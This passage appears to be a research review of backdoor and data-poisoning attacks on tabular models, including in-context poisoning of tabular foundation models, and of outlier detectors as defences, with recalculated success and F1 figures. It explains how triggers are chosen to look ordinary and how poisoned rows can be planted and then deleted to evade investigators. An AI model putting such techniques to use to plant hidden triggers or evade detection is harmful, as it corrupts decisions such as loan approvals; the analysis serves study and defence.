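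The trigger's position mattered little. The attack succeeded at least 91.7% of the time on CIC-IDS2017 and 96.7% on N-BaIoT, whether the trigger was in the first, middle, last or randomly chosen columns. Mislabelling rows without adding a trigger had a much weaker effect. When Nassiri and colleagues relabelled malicious rows as benign at a rate of 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still classified 98.9% of the CIC-IDS2017 test rows correctly and TabICL 88.2%.

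These results come from easy conditions for the attacker. All the models were almost perfectly accurate on both datasets, and the fixed trigger was extreme, at 10 standard deviations above the mean. Nassiri and colleagues also list milder triggers, from 0.25 to 8 standard deviations, but don't report separate success rates for them.

XGBoost's attack success rate was zero at every poisoning rate. Nassiri and colleagues used it as a negative control and trained it on the clean version of the 2,000 rows, so it had no chance to learn the trigger, and the result doesn't test whether XGBoost resists backdoors. It does show that the trigger alone doesn't make an unpoisoned XGBoost model classify malicious traffic as benign.

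### Redirecting one chosen row

In a study from the same month, *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, Alparslan (2026) attacked the context without a trigger. The attack added a mislabeled copy of one row at a time to the context, and the study checked whether the model then misclassified the original. This is targeted poisoning in the taxonomy used earlier. An attacker who wants ten loans approved this way must plant copies of all ten applications, whereas an attacker with a backdoor plants one set of rows and can then give the trigger to any applicant.

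Across 30 datasets, one mislabelled copy of a row changed an average of 53% of TabICL's correct predictions and 65% of TabPFN's. Three copies changed 94% and 97%, respectively. Copies with the correct label changed almost none, so the wrong label caused the effect. Performance on other rows hardly changed.

TabPFN-3.5, the version in this study, makes it possible to see how much each context row contributes. It gives context row $j$ a weight $a_j$, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of class $y$ is the total weight of the rows with that label:

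$$P(y) = \sum_{j:\, y_j = y} a_j$$

Where one copy changed the prediction, that copy had only 31% of the weight on average. It also raised the weight on genuine rows of the wrong class, which share its label, to 45%, about four times the level before the attack. With three copies, the copies alone had 72% of the weight.

Adding a single mislabelled copy of the chosen row never changed its prediction if the context already contained an identical genuine row with the correct label.

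Unlike Nassiri and colleagues, Alparslan also trained ordinary models on the poisoned rows. One copy changed 98.7% of correct predictions for a random forest, 52% for CatBoost (another gradient-boosting program) and 1.8% for a logistic regression. The forest was probably so vulnerable because, with the usual settings, each tree trains on a random sample that contains any given row about 63% of the time, and it keeps splitting until its leaves contain only one class. About 63% of the trees therefore place the chosen row in a leaf with the wrong label, which is enough to win the vote. A logistic regression has only one weight per column, and a single row among hundreds or thousands barely changes those weights.

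Foundation models also change how long an attack lasts. A trained model keeps its backdoor until the lender retrains it, even if someone has already deleted the poisoned rows. A foundation model that reads a live database loses the backdoor as soon as those rows are gone from its context. But as Alparslan points out, an attacker with write access can add a row just before a prediction and delete it afterwards, so an investigator would find no poisoned row in the table.

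### Which tests involved categories

Only some of these experiments used tables with categorical columns, and fewer allowed the trigger to change them.

| Experiment | Tables with categorical columns | Could the trigger change categories? |
|---|---|---|
| CatBack on XGBoost, on Vertex AI and with 10% of the data | Adult Census Income, Bank Marketing, Forest Cover Type | Yes |
| CatBack with altered test rows or drift | Adult Census Income, Forest Cover Type | Yes |
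| Tabdoor on XGBoost | Forest Cover Type, LOAN | No, only columns treated as numerical |
| Tabdoor on DeepFM | LOAN | No, only columns treated as numerical |
| Nassiri and colleagues | None | No |
| Alparslan | None | No |

The loan grades and sub-grades that Tabdoor altered on LOAN began as letter codes, but they have a natural order, unlike occupations.

CatBack is the only attack covered here that could transfer a trigger in an unordered categorical column to another model. However, its shifts to the numerical columns might account for most of its success on XGBoost and Vertex AI.

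Neither study provides evidence about categorical triggers in tabular foundation models. Alparslan deliberately left out categorical columns so that differences in how the models handle them wouldn't affect the comparison.

Researchers could test the effect of encoding directly with fairly little work. They could poison Adult Census Income once with a trigger that changes only occupation and marital status, then train the same model on one-hot, ordinal and frequency-encoded copies of the poisoned table. Training several times on each copy would show whether the encoding changes the attack success rate by more than chance would explain.

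## What clean accuracy and attack success rate do and do not show

Researchers judge almost all of these attacks by clean accuracy and attack success rate. Either number can look right for reasons unrelated to a working backdoor.

Pleiter and colleagues found clean accuracy so close to the baseline that they largely stopped discussing it, and Tajalli and colleagues also describe it as unaffected. The table below shows Tajalli and colleagues' baseline accuracy with ordinal encoding and their clean accuracy at a poisoning rate of 2%. The target is class 1, except for XGBoost on HIGGS, where it is class 0.

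| Table | FT-Transformer | SAINT | TabNet | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 86.40 → 86.35 | 86.37 → 85.74 | 85.52 → 86.04 | 85.18 → 85.20 |
| Bank Marketing | 87.01 → 86.43 | 85.45 → 85.85 | 81.82 → 82.22 | 85.27 → 84.51 |
| Forest Cover Type | 96.30 → 96.28 | 96.95 → 96.73 | 94.56 → 94.54 | 96.51 → 96.51 |
| Credit Card Fraud | 99.95 → 99.95 | 99.94 → 99.94 | 99.87 → 96.93 | 99.95 → 99.96 |
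| HIGGS | 79.44 → 83.96 | 79.89 → 80.64 | 77.85 → 78.48 | 76.23 → 77.35 |

An accuracy near 86% on Adult's 6,513 test rows has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so chance could explain every change in the first row. The same goes for Bank Marketing, whose test set is smaller. The HIGGS results and TabNet's drop on Credit Card Fraud are harder to explain by chance.

### When genuine rows carry the trigger

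A backdoor can spoil the prediction for a clean row only if that row activates it. For a trigger that overwrites columns, these are mainly the rows that already contain the trigger's values by chance. Their share of the table is the collision rate, $c$, and they affect both clean accuracy and attack success rate.

Take all the training rows with the trigger's values. The poisoned ones make up a share $\epsilon$ of the table, and all of them have the target label. The genuine ones make up a share $c$, and a fraction $p$ of those have the target label. The probability that a row with the trigger has the target label is then

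$$P(\text{target} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{\epsilon + cp}{\epsilon + c}$$

Suppose the loan table has 200 poisoned rows per 10,000, and 80 genuine applicants are also 41-year-old clerks living with relatives. If the lender approved 16 of them, 216 of the 280 matching rows are labeled "approve", or 77%. If the attacker had picked values shared by 4,000 genuine applicants, and the lender had approved 800 of them, only 1,000 of the 4,200 matching rows would be labeled "approve", or 24%, and the backdoor would fail.

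A model that looked only at the trigger's columns would predict the target class whenever this probability exceeded 50%. For $p$ below one half, that requires

$$c < \frac{\epsilon}{1 - 2p}$$

With a poisoning rate of 2% and $p$ = 20%, the limit is 3.3%. The last column below shows the model's largest possible loss in clean accuracy, which is $c(1-p)$ if the backdoor works.

| Collision rate | Matching rows with the target label | Prediction for triggered rows | Largest loss of clean accuracy |
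|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | target | 0 |
| 0.8% | 77% | target | 0.64 points |
| 2% | 60% | target | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 33% | other class | 0 |
| 40% | 24% | other class | 0 |

In this example, clean accuracy barely changes whether the backdoor works or fails. If few genuine rows match the trigger, the backdoor works, but the model misclassifies only those rows. If many match, they outweigh the poisoned rows, and the model still classifies them correctly. The loss in clean accuracy peaks at 2.7 points, just below the limit. At a poisoning rate of 10%, the limit rises to 16.7% and the peak loss to 13.3 points, so clean accuracy should fall visibly when a table is heavily poisoned and the trigger is common.

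### Tabdoor on Adult Census Income

Collisions could explain why Tabdoor's success rate on Adult was only 2% to 19%. The trigger used the modes of three numerical columns, and the table has five such columns. In the public version of the table, the approximate shares of rows at each mode are:

| Column | Mode | Share of rows |
|---|---|---|
| Capital loss | 0 | 95% |
| Capital gain | 0 | 92% |
| Hours worked per week | 40 | 47% |
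| Years of education (coded) | 9, a high-school graduate | 32% |
| Age | 36 | 3% |

If the columns were independent, about 41% of rows would have no capital gain, no capital loss and a 40-hour week. With $p$ = 20%, slightly below the 24% of people in the whole table who earn over $50,000, the formula gives a probability of about 24%, so the backdoor should fail. If the trigger instead combined age, education and capital gain, only about 0.8% of rows would match, the probability would be 77%, and the backdoor should work.

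Exact collisions can explain the failure only if age was not one of the three columns. Tajalli and colleagues say they used the most important columns but don't name them. Age is a plausible choice, since it helps predict income.

The collision rate depends on the table and the trigger, so it is the same for all four models. On Adult, Tabdoor failed against all of them, which is consistent with too many collisions. On Bank Marketing, it succeeded 99% of the time against XGBoost but only 24% against TabNet. Collisions alone can't explain that gap, so TabNet must have had trouble learning a pattern that XGBoost learned.

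### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts matching rows but doesn't account for how hard a trigger is to learn. When no clean row matches the trigger, it gives 100% for any number of poisoned rows, yet Pleiter and colleagues needed poisoning rates of up to 3% for such triggers. They suggest that the in-range trigger is harder to learn because no single value should activate the backdoor. The formula also ignores clean rows with two of the three trigger values, which work against the poisoned rows during training.

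The formula also ignores the other columns. The attacker spreads poisoned rows across all kinds of applicants, whereas the genuine 41-year-old clerks may have similar incomes. A model could learn to approve applicants with the trigger except at those incomes. The backdoor would then survive more collisions than the formula predicts.

The probability also doesn't predict the attack success rate. If it is 77%, a model that always picks the more likely class would assign every triggered row to the target class, for a success rate of 100%. The formula doesn't apply to CatBack, because CatBack's shifts produce different values in different rows. The relevant collisions for CatBack are genuine rows in the same region of the table.

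An attacker can estimate the collision rate in advance. Pleiter and colleagues note that even someone with only a small part of the data can search it for a rare combination of common values. If an attacker checks 3,256 rows of Adult, a tenth of the table, and finds no match, they can be 95% confident that the true collision rate is below 0.1%. At a poisoning rate of 2%, a collision rate that low would put the probability above 96%.

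### One poisoned row

Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that one poisoned row can be enough to plant a backdoor if no genuine row counteracts the trigger. Earlier proofs required either many poisoned rows or an attacker who knew every clean row or their exact distribution. The paper's first version covered only linear models. The current version adds networks of any depth built from ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input.

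For a linear classifier, the model is a list of column weights $f$. It assigns a row $x$ to the target class if $f^\top x \geq 0$. With labels $y$ of +1 for the target class and −1 for the other, training minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\lVert f \rVert^2 + C \sum_{(x,y)} \max(0,\ 1 - y f^\top x)$$

The first term keeps the weights small, and $C$ sets how much the data count relative to that term. The attacker adds one row $x_p$ with label +1, length $r$ and a random direction.

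At the minimum, $f$ equals $C$ times the sum of $yx$ over the rows that still have a positive loss. Suppose the poisoned row is one of them, so that $f^\top x_p < 1$. Then

$$f^\top x_p \geq C r^2 - C n \tau R r$$

The first term on the right is the poisoned row's own pull on the weights. The second is the strongest opposing pull from $n$ clean rows, if none is longer than $R$ and none has a cosine above $\tau$ with the poisoned row. When $r$ is large enough, the right side exceeds 1, which contradicts the assumption. The poisoned row must therefore satisfy $f^\top x_p \geq 1$ whenever

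$$r > \frac{1}{2}\left(n\tau R + \sqrt{n^2\tau^2R^2 + \frac{4}{C}}\right)$$

To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds $B x_p$ to any row, where $B$ is the largest absolute value of the model's output on clean rows. The output is then at least $-B + B = 0$, so the model predicts the target class.

The attacker must know $n$, $R$, $C$, $B$, the architecture and the learning algorithm, but doesn't need to see any clean rows. If the model is a network, the attacker must also know a bound on how fast the network's output changes near the poisoned row. The networks can't have bias terms, and the results apply best to very wide ones.

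The proof doesn't cover the tabular transformers or boosted trees. With its default settings, XGBoost can't give a single row its own leaf in a two-class problem, because its minimum leaf weight requires at least four rows per leaf.

The guaranteed length can also be unrealistically large. With 2,000 clean rows and $\tau$ = 0.5, the poisoned row would have to be about 1,000 times as long as the longest genuine one. This problem is worse for tables because they have few columns. A random direction has a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ with any row, which is 0.29 for 12 columns but 0.02 for the 3,072 values of a small colour image.

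Much shorter rows worked in practice. Peinemann and colleagues tested seven datasets, five of them tables. In the classification tasks, one poisoned row was enough to make the model give every triggered test row the attacker's label. For one of the tables, a two-class sample of about 50,000 rows from Forest Cover Type, one row is a poisoning rate of 0.002%. On Spambase, a table of word counts from emails, both the poisoned row and the change at test time were no longer than the longest clean row.

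### Directions that clean rows never use

The theorem is strongest when the clean rows have no component in the poisoned row's direction. Then $\tau = 0$, and any length above $1/\sqrt{C}$ is enough. Peinemann and colleagues also prove that, in this case, a linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean rows with and without the poisoned row.

Suppose the loan table has a column for foreign income that is 0 for every applicant, and $C = 1$. The attacker adds one row with 2 in that column, 0 in all the others, and the label "approve". Training sets the column's weight to 0.5. Genuine applicants all have 0 in the column, so the weight changes none of their predictions and clean accuracy exactly equals baseline accuracy. But if the model's output on clean rows is never below −3, an applicant who enters 6 in that column always gets approved.

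Peinemann and colleagues tried this by adding a column of zeros to their data. Across 100 random test rows, the clean and poisoned models' predictions were the same to two decimal places.

This attack can't be detected from clean accuracy, but anyone who sorts the foreign income column will find the single row that isn't 0. Peinemann and colleagues explicitly leave detection out of their study and suggest that an attack would be easier to hide in text and video, which have many dimensions.

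An unused direction can also run across several columns. In Forest Cover Type, each genuine plot has exactly one 1 among its 40 soil columns and one among its 4 wilderness columns. The soil total minus the wilderness total is therefore always 0, which gives the attacker an unused direction. But any row that uses it has a nonzero difference, such as a plot with two soil types and one wilderness area, so it breaks the one-hot rule and can be recognized as invalid.

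A trigger that combines common values, like Tabdoor's in-range trigger, is less conspicuous because each value also occurs in clean rows. But a linear model can't give the combination its own weight, so it has to raise the weights of the individual columns, which also affects clean rows. Trees and transformers can learn the combination itself, but they need more poisoned rows than the theorem requires.

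### Accuracy figures that don't match

On HIGGS, FT-Transformer's clean accuracy was between 83.6% and 84.0% in all eight of Tajalli and colleagues' main runs, more than 4 points above its baseline of 79.4%. If they tested on a fifth of the table, the standard error is about 0.03 points, far too small to explain the gap. Training on mislabelled rows would not help a model recognise Higgs signals, so the baseline and backdoored runs probably differed in some other way, such as training time or settings. Pleiter and colleagues' baseline for the same model was 78%, close to the 79.4%, so the 84% is the unusual figure.

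Comparing such runs can't show how much the poisoning lowered accuracy. If an unpoisoned model would have reached 86% under the same conditions, the attack lowered accuracy by 2 points, but readers couldn't tell that from the published numbers.

Forest Cover Type has a similar anomaly. XGBoost's clean accuracy was between 98.6% and 98.7% when the target was the seventh cover type, but between 96.3% and 96.6% when it was any of the other six. The other three models also had higher clean accuracy with the seventh type as the target. The choice of target should hardly affect accuracy on clean rows, and a gap of 2 points is about 40 standard errors on this table, so these runs may have used different test rows.

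TabNet's 96.93% accuracy on Credit Card Fraud may be a misprint for 99.93%, its accuracy at the 1% and 5% poisoning rates. If it is correct, the model misclassified about 3% of payments in a table where only 0.2% are fraudulent, an error rate that a bank would notice.

On that table, with "legitimate" as the target and 5% of rows poisoned, TabNet had a clean accuracy of 99.83% and an attack success rate of 100%. A model that labeled every payment legitimate would score about the same on both measures without having learned a trigger or anything about fraud. The share of frauds TabNet still caught would show whether it was doing this, but Tajalli and colleagues don't report it.

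### Success among rows that had to change class

The attack success rate also needs correcting for test rows that already belong to the target class. If these make up a share $s$ of the test and all stay in the target class, the success rate among the remaining rows is

$$\text{ASR}' = \frac{\text{ASR} - s}{1 - s}$$

If the trigger pushes some of them out of the target class, the true rate is higher, so this is the lowest value that fits the published figure.

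Tajalli and colleagues' tests on Bank Marketing and Adult included rows that already belonged to the target class. For Adult, this follows from the published attack success rate of 99.91%, because only about 1,570 test rows lie outside the larger class, and no whole number of failures among them gives that rate.

With the larger class as the target and a poisoning rate of 1%, the corrected figures in percent are:

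| Table | Model | Published rate | Rate among rows outside the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | FT-Transformer | 96.85 | 87 |
| | SAINT | 90.99 | 62 |
| | TabNet | 97.39 | 89 |
| | XGBoost | 99.11 | 96 |
| Bank Marketing | FT-Transformer | 87.33 | 73 |
| | SAINT | 96.33 | 92 |
| | TabNet | 91.27 | 81 |
| | XGBoost | 93.55 | 86 |

Counting both target classes, CatBack's published attack success rate exceeds 90% in 13 of the 16 cases on these two tables, but the corrected rate does so in only 7. These counts assume that SAINT's printed 10.00% on Bank Marketing is a misprint for 100.0%. With the value as printed, they are 12 and 6. CatBack is still a strong attack, but the claim of more than 90% "in most cases" no longer holds for the tables with ordinary categorical columns.

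### The missing test on a clean model

Even the corrected rate can include rows whose class the trigger would have changed without poisoning. Applying the trigger to an unpoisoned model gives the share to subtract. If the loan trigger gets 85% of rejected applicants approved by an unpoisoned model and 97% by the backdoored one, the poisoning contributed 12 percentage points.

Pleiter and colleagues report that their in-range trigger for HIGGS made a clean model predict the target class "in most cases", though they don't give a percentage. Their near-perfect success rates on that table are therefore weak evidence of a backdoor. On Forest Cover Type, a clean model predicted a class other than the attacker's target for high elevations, so the poisoning must have caused the attack's success there.

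Peinemann and colleagues report the control in full, giving the trigger's success rate on clean models. In the first version of their experiments, the Spambase trigger succeeded on clean models 18% of the time on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points. These figures are consistent with four runs at 0% and one at about 92%. In that one run, the trigger would have looked like a successful backdoor even though nobody had poisoned the model. For Phishing, a table about websites, the rate on clean models was 0.02%.

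CatBack needs this control more than the other attacks do, because it searches for shifts that change a clean surrogate's predictions. Tajalli and colleagues say they optimised the trigger for XGBoost until it changed TabNet's predictions to the target class. They had also trained unpoisoned models to measure baseline accuracy, so the control would have required only one more round of predictions, but they don't report it for any table.

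Some of their other results suggest that the poisoning mattered. Against FT-Transformer on Bank Marketing, the success rate rose from 87% to 100% as they poisoned more rows. If the shifts worked without poisoning, it would have stayed about the same. When they retrained TabNet on drifted Adult data, the same attack succeeded only 19% of the time, so the shifts alone can't have been enough to change that model's predictions. But the drift had also altered a quarter of the columns, which may have weakened the shifts, and neither result shows how often the attack would succeed against a clean model in the main experiments.

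## Whether poisoned rows look like outliers

A high attack success rate is of little use if the lender finds and deletes the poisoned rows before training. An attack can be concealed in the data, so that someone with the table can't tell which rows were altered, or in the model, so that someone with the trained model can't tell it contains a backdoor. It can have one kind of concealment without the other. For example, a lender that buys a finished model never sees the poisoned rows, so their values could be absurd.

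Tajalli and colleagues similarly distinguish "imperceptibility" from "stealthiness". A change to a row is imperceptible if a person or a simple statistical check would miss it. Stealthiness is how well the whole attack evades detection, including in the model's internals, so a perceptible trigger can still get past every automated defence.

### Measuring how much a row has changed

Researchers who attack image models can measure the distance between pixels or use scores that imitate human vision. Tables have no accepted equivalent. Pleiter and colleagues point out that tables exist mainly for machines to read, so human perception is not an obvious standard either.

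The closest work concerns adversarial examples. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, list seven properties of a well-hidden change. They give formulas for four:

- Proximity is the distance between the altered row and the original.
- Sparsity is the number of columns that changed.
- Deviation is the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how columns vary together.
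- Sensitivity adds up the changes in the numerical columns, each divided by the column's standard deviation.

They judge the other three by looking at examples: whether fixed attributes such as date of birth stayed the same, whether each value is possible, and whether related columns still agree. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark for adversarial attacks on tables, measures the same four quantities.

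Suppose an attacker turns a 52-year-old nurse with an income of 24,000 into a 40-year-old driver with an income of 33,000. If the standard deviations are 12 years and 20,000, age changes by 1 standard deviation and income by 0.45. The sensitivity is 1.45, and the new occupation adds nothing to it. In the squared distance under one-hot encoding, however, occupation adds 2, while the two numerical columns together add only 1.2. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (He, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes the same imbalance, which tends to steer an attacker's search away from categories.

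He and colleagues (2024) chose one-hot encoding because ordinal codes would add a false order to the categories. But their deviation measure needs the inverse of a covariance matrix, and the one-hot columns for a feature such as occupation always add up to 1, so the matrix has no inverse. The user must either drop a column or use an approximate inverse.

Davidow and Matteson (2020), in *Factor Analysis of Mixed Data for Anomaly Detection*, use a distance that depends on how common each category is. If two rows have different categories, held by shares $p_a$ and $p_b$ of the table, the column adds

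$$\frac{1}{p_a} + \frac{1}{p_b}$$

to their squared distance. With 50 clerks, 50 drivers, 30 nurses and 20 teachers, changing a clerk to a driver adds 6, and changing a nurse to a teacher adds 12.5. An occupation held by one applicant in 1,000 is about 32 standard deviations from clerk. By this measure, a trigger made of rare categories is very conspicuous and one made of modes is much less so.

Tajalli and colleagues sketch their own two-part score. It measures how similar each column's value is to the original and how well the change preserves relations between columns, such as the link between a patient's age and diagnosis. They don't say how to combine the two parts, and they expect that describing the relations may take a specialist in each field.

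A score like this is hard for a lender to use as a defense, because it compares the altered row with an original that the lender never sees. A nurse's row can be changed a great deal and still describe an ordinary applicant, such as a 40-year-old driver earning 33,000. Changing only "wife" to "husband" alters a single column but could produce a record that contradicts the person's sex. These measures are also computed one row at a time, whereas a backdoor attacker puts the trigger into hundreds of rows.

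He and colleagues (2025) come closer to what a defender needs. They train a variational autoencoder to turn each mixed row into a short list of numbers, then count an altered row as an outlier if its list is too far from those of the training rows. Their in-distribution success rate is

$$\text{IDSR} = \text{ASR} \times (1 - \text{outlier rate})$$

where ASR is the share of altered rows that the model misclassifies. On Adult, a one-step gradient attack on a simple neural network succeeded 95.8% of the time, but 78.2% of its rows were outliers, so its IDSR was only 20.8%. An attack that searched within the autoencoder's own number lists succeeded 51.0% of the time, with 16.5% outliers and an IDSR of 42.6%.

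The comparison favours the second attack, because the same autoencoder produces the rows and is used to test them. The test as printed is also too lenient, because it compares a distance with a cutoff meant for squared distances. For the Adult dataset, this gives a limit of 26.3 instead of the correct 5.1. If the code does the same, the true outlier rates are higher than reported.

### How Isolation Forest and DBSCAN work

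Tajalli and colleagues tested CatBack's poisoned tables with two common outlier detectors. Isolation Forest relies on the idea that a few random splits are enough to separate an unusual row from the rest:

1. Draw a small random sample of rows.
2. Pick a random column, and a random split point between its lowest and highest values in the sample.
3. Keep splitting both parts until every row is alone or the tree reaches a height limit.
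4. Build many such trees and average the number of splits each row needs.
5. Flag the rows that need the fewest.

*Outlier detection for mixed-type data* (2023) uses 500 trees, each built on a sample of 256 rows. The usual score is $2^{-h/c}$, where $h$ is the average number of splits needed to isolate the row and $c$ is the number expected for the sample size, about 10.2 for 256 rows. A row that needs 10.2 splits scores 0.5, and one that needs 5 scores 0.71. The user sets either a cutoff score or the share of rows to flag.

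DBSCAN groups rows by distance:

1. Choose a radius and a minimum number of rows.
2. Mark a row as a core row if at least that many rows lie within the radius.
3. Join core rows that are within the radius of each other into clusters, and add any other row that is within the radius of a core row.
4. Treat all the remaining rows as outliers.

Because Isolation Forest splits on one column at a time, it tends to miss rows that combine common values in an unusual way. DBSCAN compares whole rows, so it has a better chance of detecting them. But if the poisoned rows are close enough together, they can form their own cluster and go undetected.

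### The defender has to encode categories too

Both detectors normally need numbers, so the defender faces the same choice of encoding as the attacker. Each encoding makes different rows look strange:

| Encoding | Isolation Forest | DBSCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | One split can separate a rare occupation at either end of the order, but one in the middle takes two | Clerks are closer to drivers than to teachers |
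| One-hot | One split can separate any rare occupation | All occupations are equally far apart |
| Frequency | Rare occupations lie together at one end | Equally common occupations almost coincide |

With ordinal codes, renaming an occupation can change which applicants look unusual. *Detecting Anomalous User Behavior Using an Extended Isolation Forest Algorithm* (2016) still numbers the categories in an arbitrary order. *Homophily Outlier Detection in Non-IID Categorical Data* (2021) reports that Isolation Forest did better with one-hot encoding than with a frequency code, which assigns $\ln(N/c)$ to a category that appears in $c$ of the $N$ rows.

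In the version of Adult that He and colleagues (2024) used, one-hot encoding turned 8 categorical columns into 98, alongside 4 numerical ones. About 96% of the columns that Isolation Forest could pick were then 0/1 indicators, so it would seldom split on age or income.

*Isolation forests* (2021) avoids codes by sending one category down one branch and the rest down the other. *Detecting Outliers in High-dimensional Data with Mixed Variable Types* (2021) notes that Isolation Forest often does very well on mixed data, even though its designers intended it for continuous columns. But a detector that models the relations between columns beat it on data with many discrete columns.

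The radius matters most for DBSCAN. If the defender uses one-hot encoding and a radius below $\sqrt{2}$, two applicants can be neighbours only if all their categories match. In a table with seven categorical columns, many genuine applicants would have too few neighbours and count as outliers. Tajalli and colleagues don't state the encoding, scaling, radius or minimum count they used.

### CatBack's outlier results, recalculated

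Tajalli and colleagues report results for two tables, with 2% of the rows poisoned and class 1 as the target, and say the other tables behaved similarly. The last two columns below are calculated from their counts.

| Table | Detector | Clean rows flagged | Poisoned rows flagged | Poisoned rows expected by chance | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | Isolation Forest | 520 of 25,528 (2.0%) | 0 of 520 | 10 | 0 |
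| | DBSCAN | 14,204 of 25,528 (55.6%) | 94 of 520 (18.1%) | 285 | 0.013 |
| Forest Cover Type | Isolation Forest | 9,296 of 455,513 (2.0%) | 0 of 9,296 | 186 | 0 |
| | DBSCAN | 63,079 of 455,513 (13.8%) | 2,123 of 9,296 (22.8%) | 1,304 | 0.057 |

F1 combines the share of poisoned rows that the detector finds with the share of flagged rows that are poisoned:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{poisoned rows flagged}}{\text{all rows flagged} + \text{all poisoned rows}}$$

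In both tables, Isolation Forest flagged exactly as many rows as the attacker had poisoned, so Tajalli and colleagues probably gave it the true poisoning rate, which a real lender wouldn't know.

Even with this help, the detector found none of the poisoned rows. A random pick of 520 Adult rows would have caught about 10, with about a 1 in 40,000 chance of catching none. The detector must therefore score the poisoned rows as more ordinary than average, as expected from a loss that pulls values towards the modes. This also makes it less likely that CatBack succeeds by pushing rows to the rare extremes of single columns.

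Catching none of the poisoned rows is still surprising. The attacker adds the shifts to randomly chosen rows, so about 186 of the Cover Type rows should have been among the strangest 2% before the attack. The shifts would have had to make all of these look ordinary. The soil columns may explain how, because a rare soil type makes a plot easy to isolate and a negative shift can erase that soil type. A plot with no soil type has the most common value in all 40 soil columns, so Isolation Forest could rate it as very ordinary even though no such plot can exist.

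DBSCAN's result on Adult provides little evidence about CatBack because the settings were unusable. DBSCAN flagged more than half of the clean rows, which is more than any lender would delete, perhaps because the radius was too small for the encoding. Flagging every row would have given an F1 of 0.039, three times DBSCAN's score. The poisoned rows again looked more ordinary than the clean ones, since DBSCAN flagged them only a third as often.

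On Cover Type, the printed F1 is wrong. Tajalli and colleagues give it as 0.0143 and state that DBSCAN never exceeded 0.02, but their counts give

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 2{,}123}{65{,}202 + 9{,}296} \approx 0.057$$

The F1 score is probably wrong rather than the counts, because the counts add up to the same totals of clean and poisoned rows as in the Isolation Forest test.

On this table, DBSCAN flagged 23% of the poisoned rows and 14% of the clean ones, a difference far too large to be luck with this many rows. It was still a poor defence, since the lender would lose about 30 clean rows for every poisoned one removed. The contrast with Isolation Forest suggests that the poisoned rows may have had common values in uncommon combinations, which only a comparison of whole rows would detect.

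Tajalli and colleagues report no outlier results for BadNets or Tabdoor, so these tests don't show whether CatBack hides its poisoned rows better than simpler attacks do. Pleiter and colleagues expected modes to be hard to notice as trigger values, but none of the three defences they tried detects outliers in the table itself.

### Tuned detectors

Whether a detector finds poisoned rows can depend on which features it uses. In the malware tests by Severi and colleagues, Isolation Forest worked against two of the three triggers, but only on a reduced set of features. In those two cases, deleting the flagged files let the model recognise more than 99% of triggered malware again. With all the features, Isolation Forest also failed on other data, finding none of the poisoned Android apps and 12.5% of the poisoned PDF files.

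How well outliers are detected also depends on the scoring rule. *Isolation forests* reports the AUROC, the probability that a random outlier gets a higher score than a random normal row, on tables whose columns had been cut into categories. On one of these tables, Musk, the AUROC was 0.89 for a score based on the number of splits and nearly 1.00 for a score based on density.

Newer detectors may also do better. *From Zero to Hero* (2026) presents OUTFORMER, a pretrained outlier detector that beat Isolation Forest on five of seven datasets in a test on categorical data, although its pretraining did not treat categories specially. It can only take a limited number of columns, so the user of a wide table must either compress the categories into 100 numerical columns or drop some one-hot columns. The five wins came with the method that drops columns, which could remove the trigger's columns.

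A lender has no labelled poisoned rows to tune a detector on, but it could make some by planting its own triggers in a trusted table. It could then choose the detector settings that find those rows and use them on the new data. This would work best if the lender's triggers resembled the attacker's.

The AUROC would also have been more informative for CatBack than a single cutoff. A value well below 0.5 would mean that the poisoned rows consistently look more ordinary than the clean ones, and a lender could then search for them among the most ordinary rows.

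### Too many common values

Some detectors treat anything frequent as normal. Davidow and Matteson describe one that multiplies the frequencies of a row's values. A row with the most common value in every column gets the most normal score possible, even if no genuine row has that combination. FPOF, a detector tested in *Homophily Outlier Detection in Non-IID Categorical Data*, treats frequent combinations of values as normal. If an attacker writes the same three values into 2% of the rows, that combination may become frequent enough to count as normal.

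A lender could instead look for combinations of values that occur more often than expected from how common each value is on its own. Suppose three columns are unrelated, and in each one 5% of applicants have the most common value. In a table of 10,000 rows, about one row would have all three values by chance, so 200 such rows would be obvious. Real columns are often related, so the lender would need an older, trusted table to know which combinations are normally common. This check works better against Tabdoor's fixed trigger than against CatBack's, which leaves different values in different rows.

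Severi and colleagues tried a related idea with HDBSCAN, a clustering method similar to DBSCAN. They expected the poisoned files to form a tight cluster, so they removed files from clusters that looked too uniform. Against the trigger made of rare values, this removed 64% of the poisoned files but also about 34% of the unpoisoned benign files. Against the trigger made of values that occur together in real files, it removed 27% of the poisoned files and 38% of the unpoisoned benign ones, which is worse than removing files at random.

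### Combinations that can't occur

Because CatBack rounds each column separately, some poisoned rows may combine categories that can't go together. A lender could list the category pairs that never occur in trusted data and flag any new row that contains one. If the lender has few trusted rows, the list would also include pairs that are rare but possible.

Davidow and Matteson's method looks for rows that break the usual relations between columns, without needing a list of those relations. It combines the columns into new dimensions and orders these by how much the rows vary along each, from most to least. Outliers often stand out in the last few dimensions, where genuine rows hardly vary. In Cover Type, a plot with no soil type should stand out there because it breaks the one-hot rule. Nobody seems to have tested such a detector on CatBack's rows.

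### Labels that disagree with similar rows

A dirty-label attacker has to change the label in many rows, but Isolation Forest and DBSCAN don't use the label. A lender could check the labels by training a model on trusted rows and flagging every new row whose label differs from the model's prediction. This requires trusted rows because a model trained on the poisoned table would learn the backdoor and predict the attacker's labels.

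This works better when the genuine labels are easier to predict. In the Adult experiment, about 395 of the 520 poisoned rows would have needed a new label, since the rest already belonged to the target class. A model with 85% accuracy would mispredict about 3,800 genuine labels, so even if all 395 relabelled rows were flagged, fewer than one flagged row in ten would be poisoned. On Cover Type, where accuracy is about 96.5%, the same calculation gives nearly one in four, compared with one in 31 for DBSCAN.

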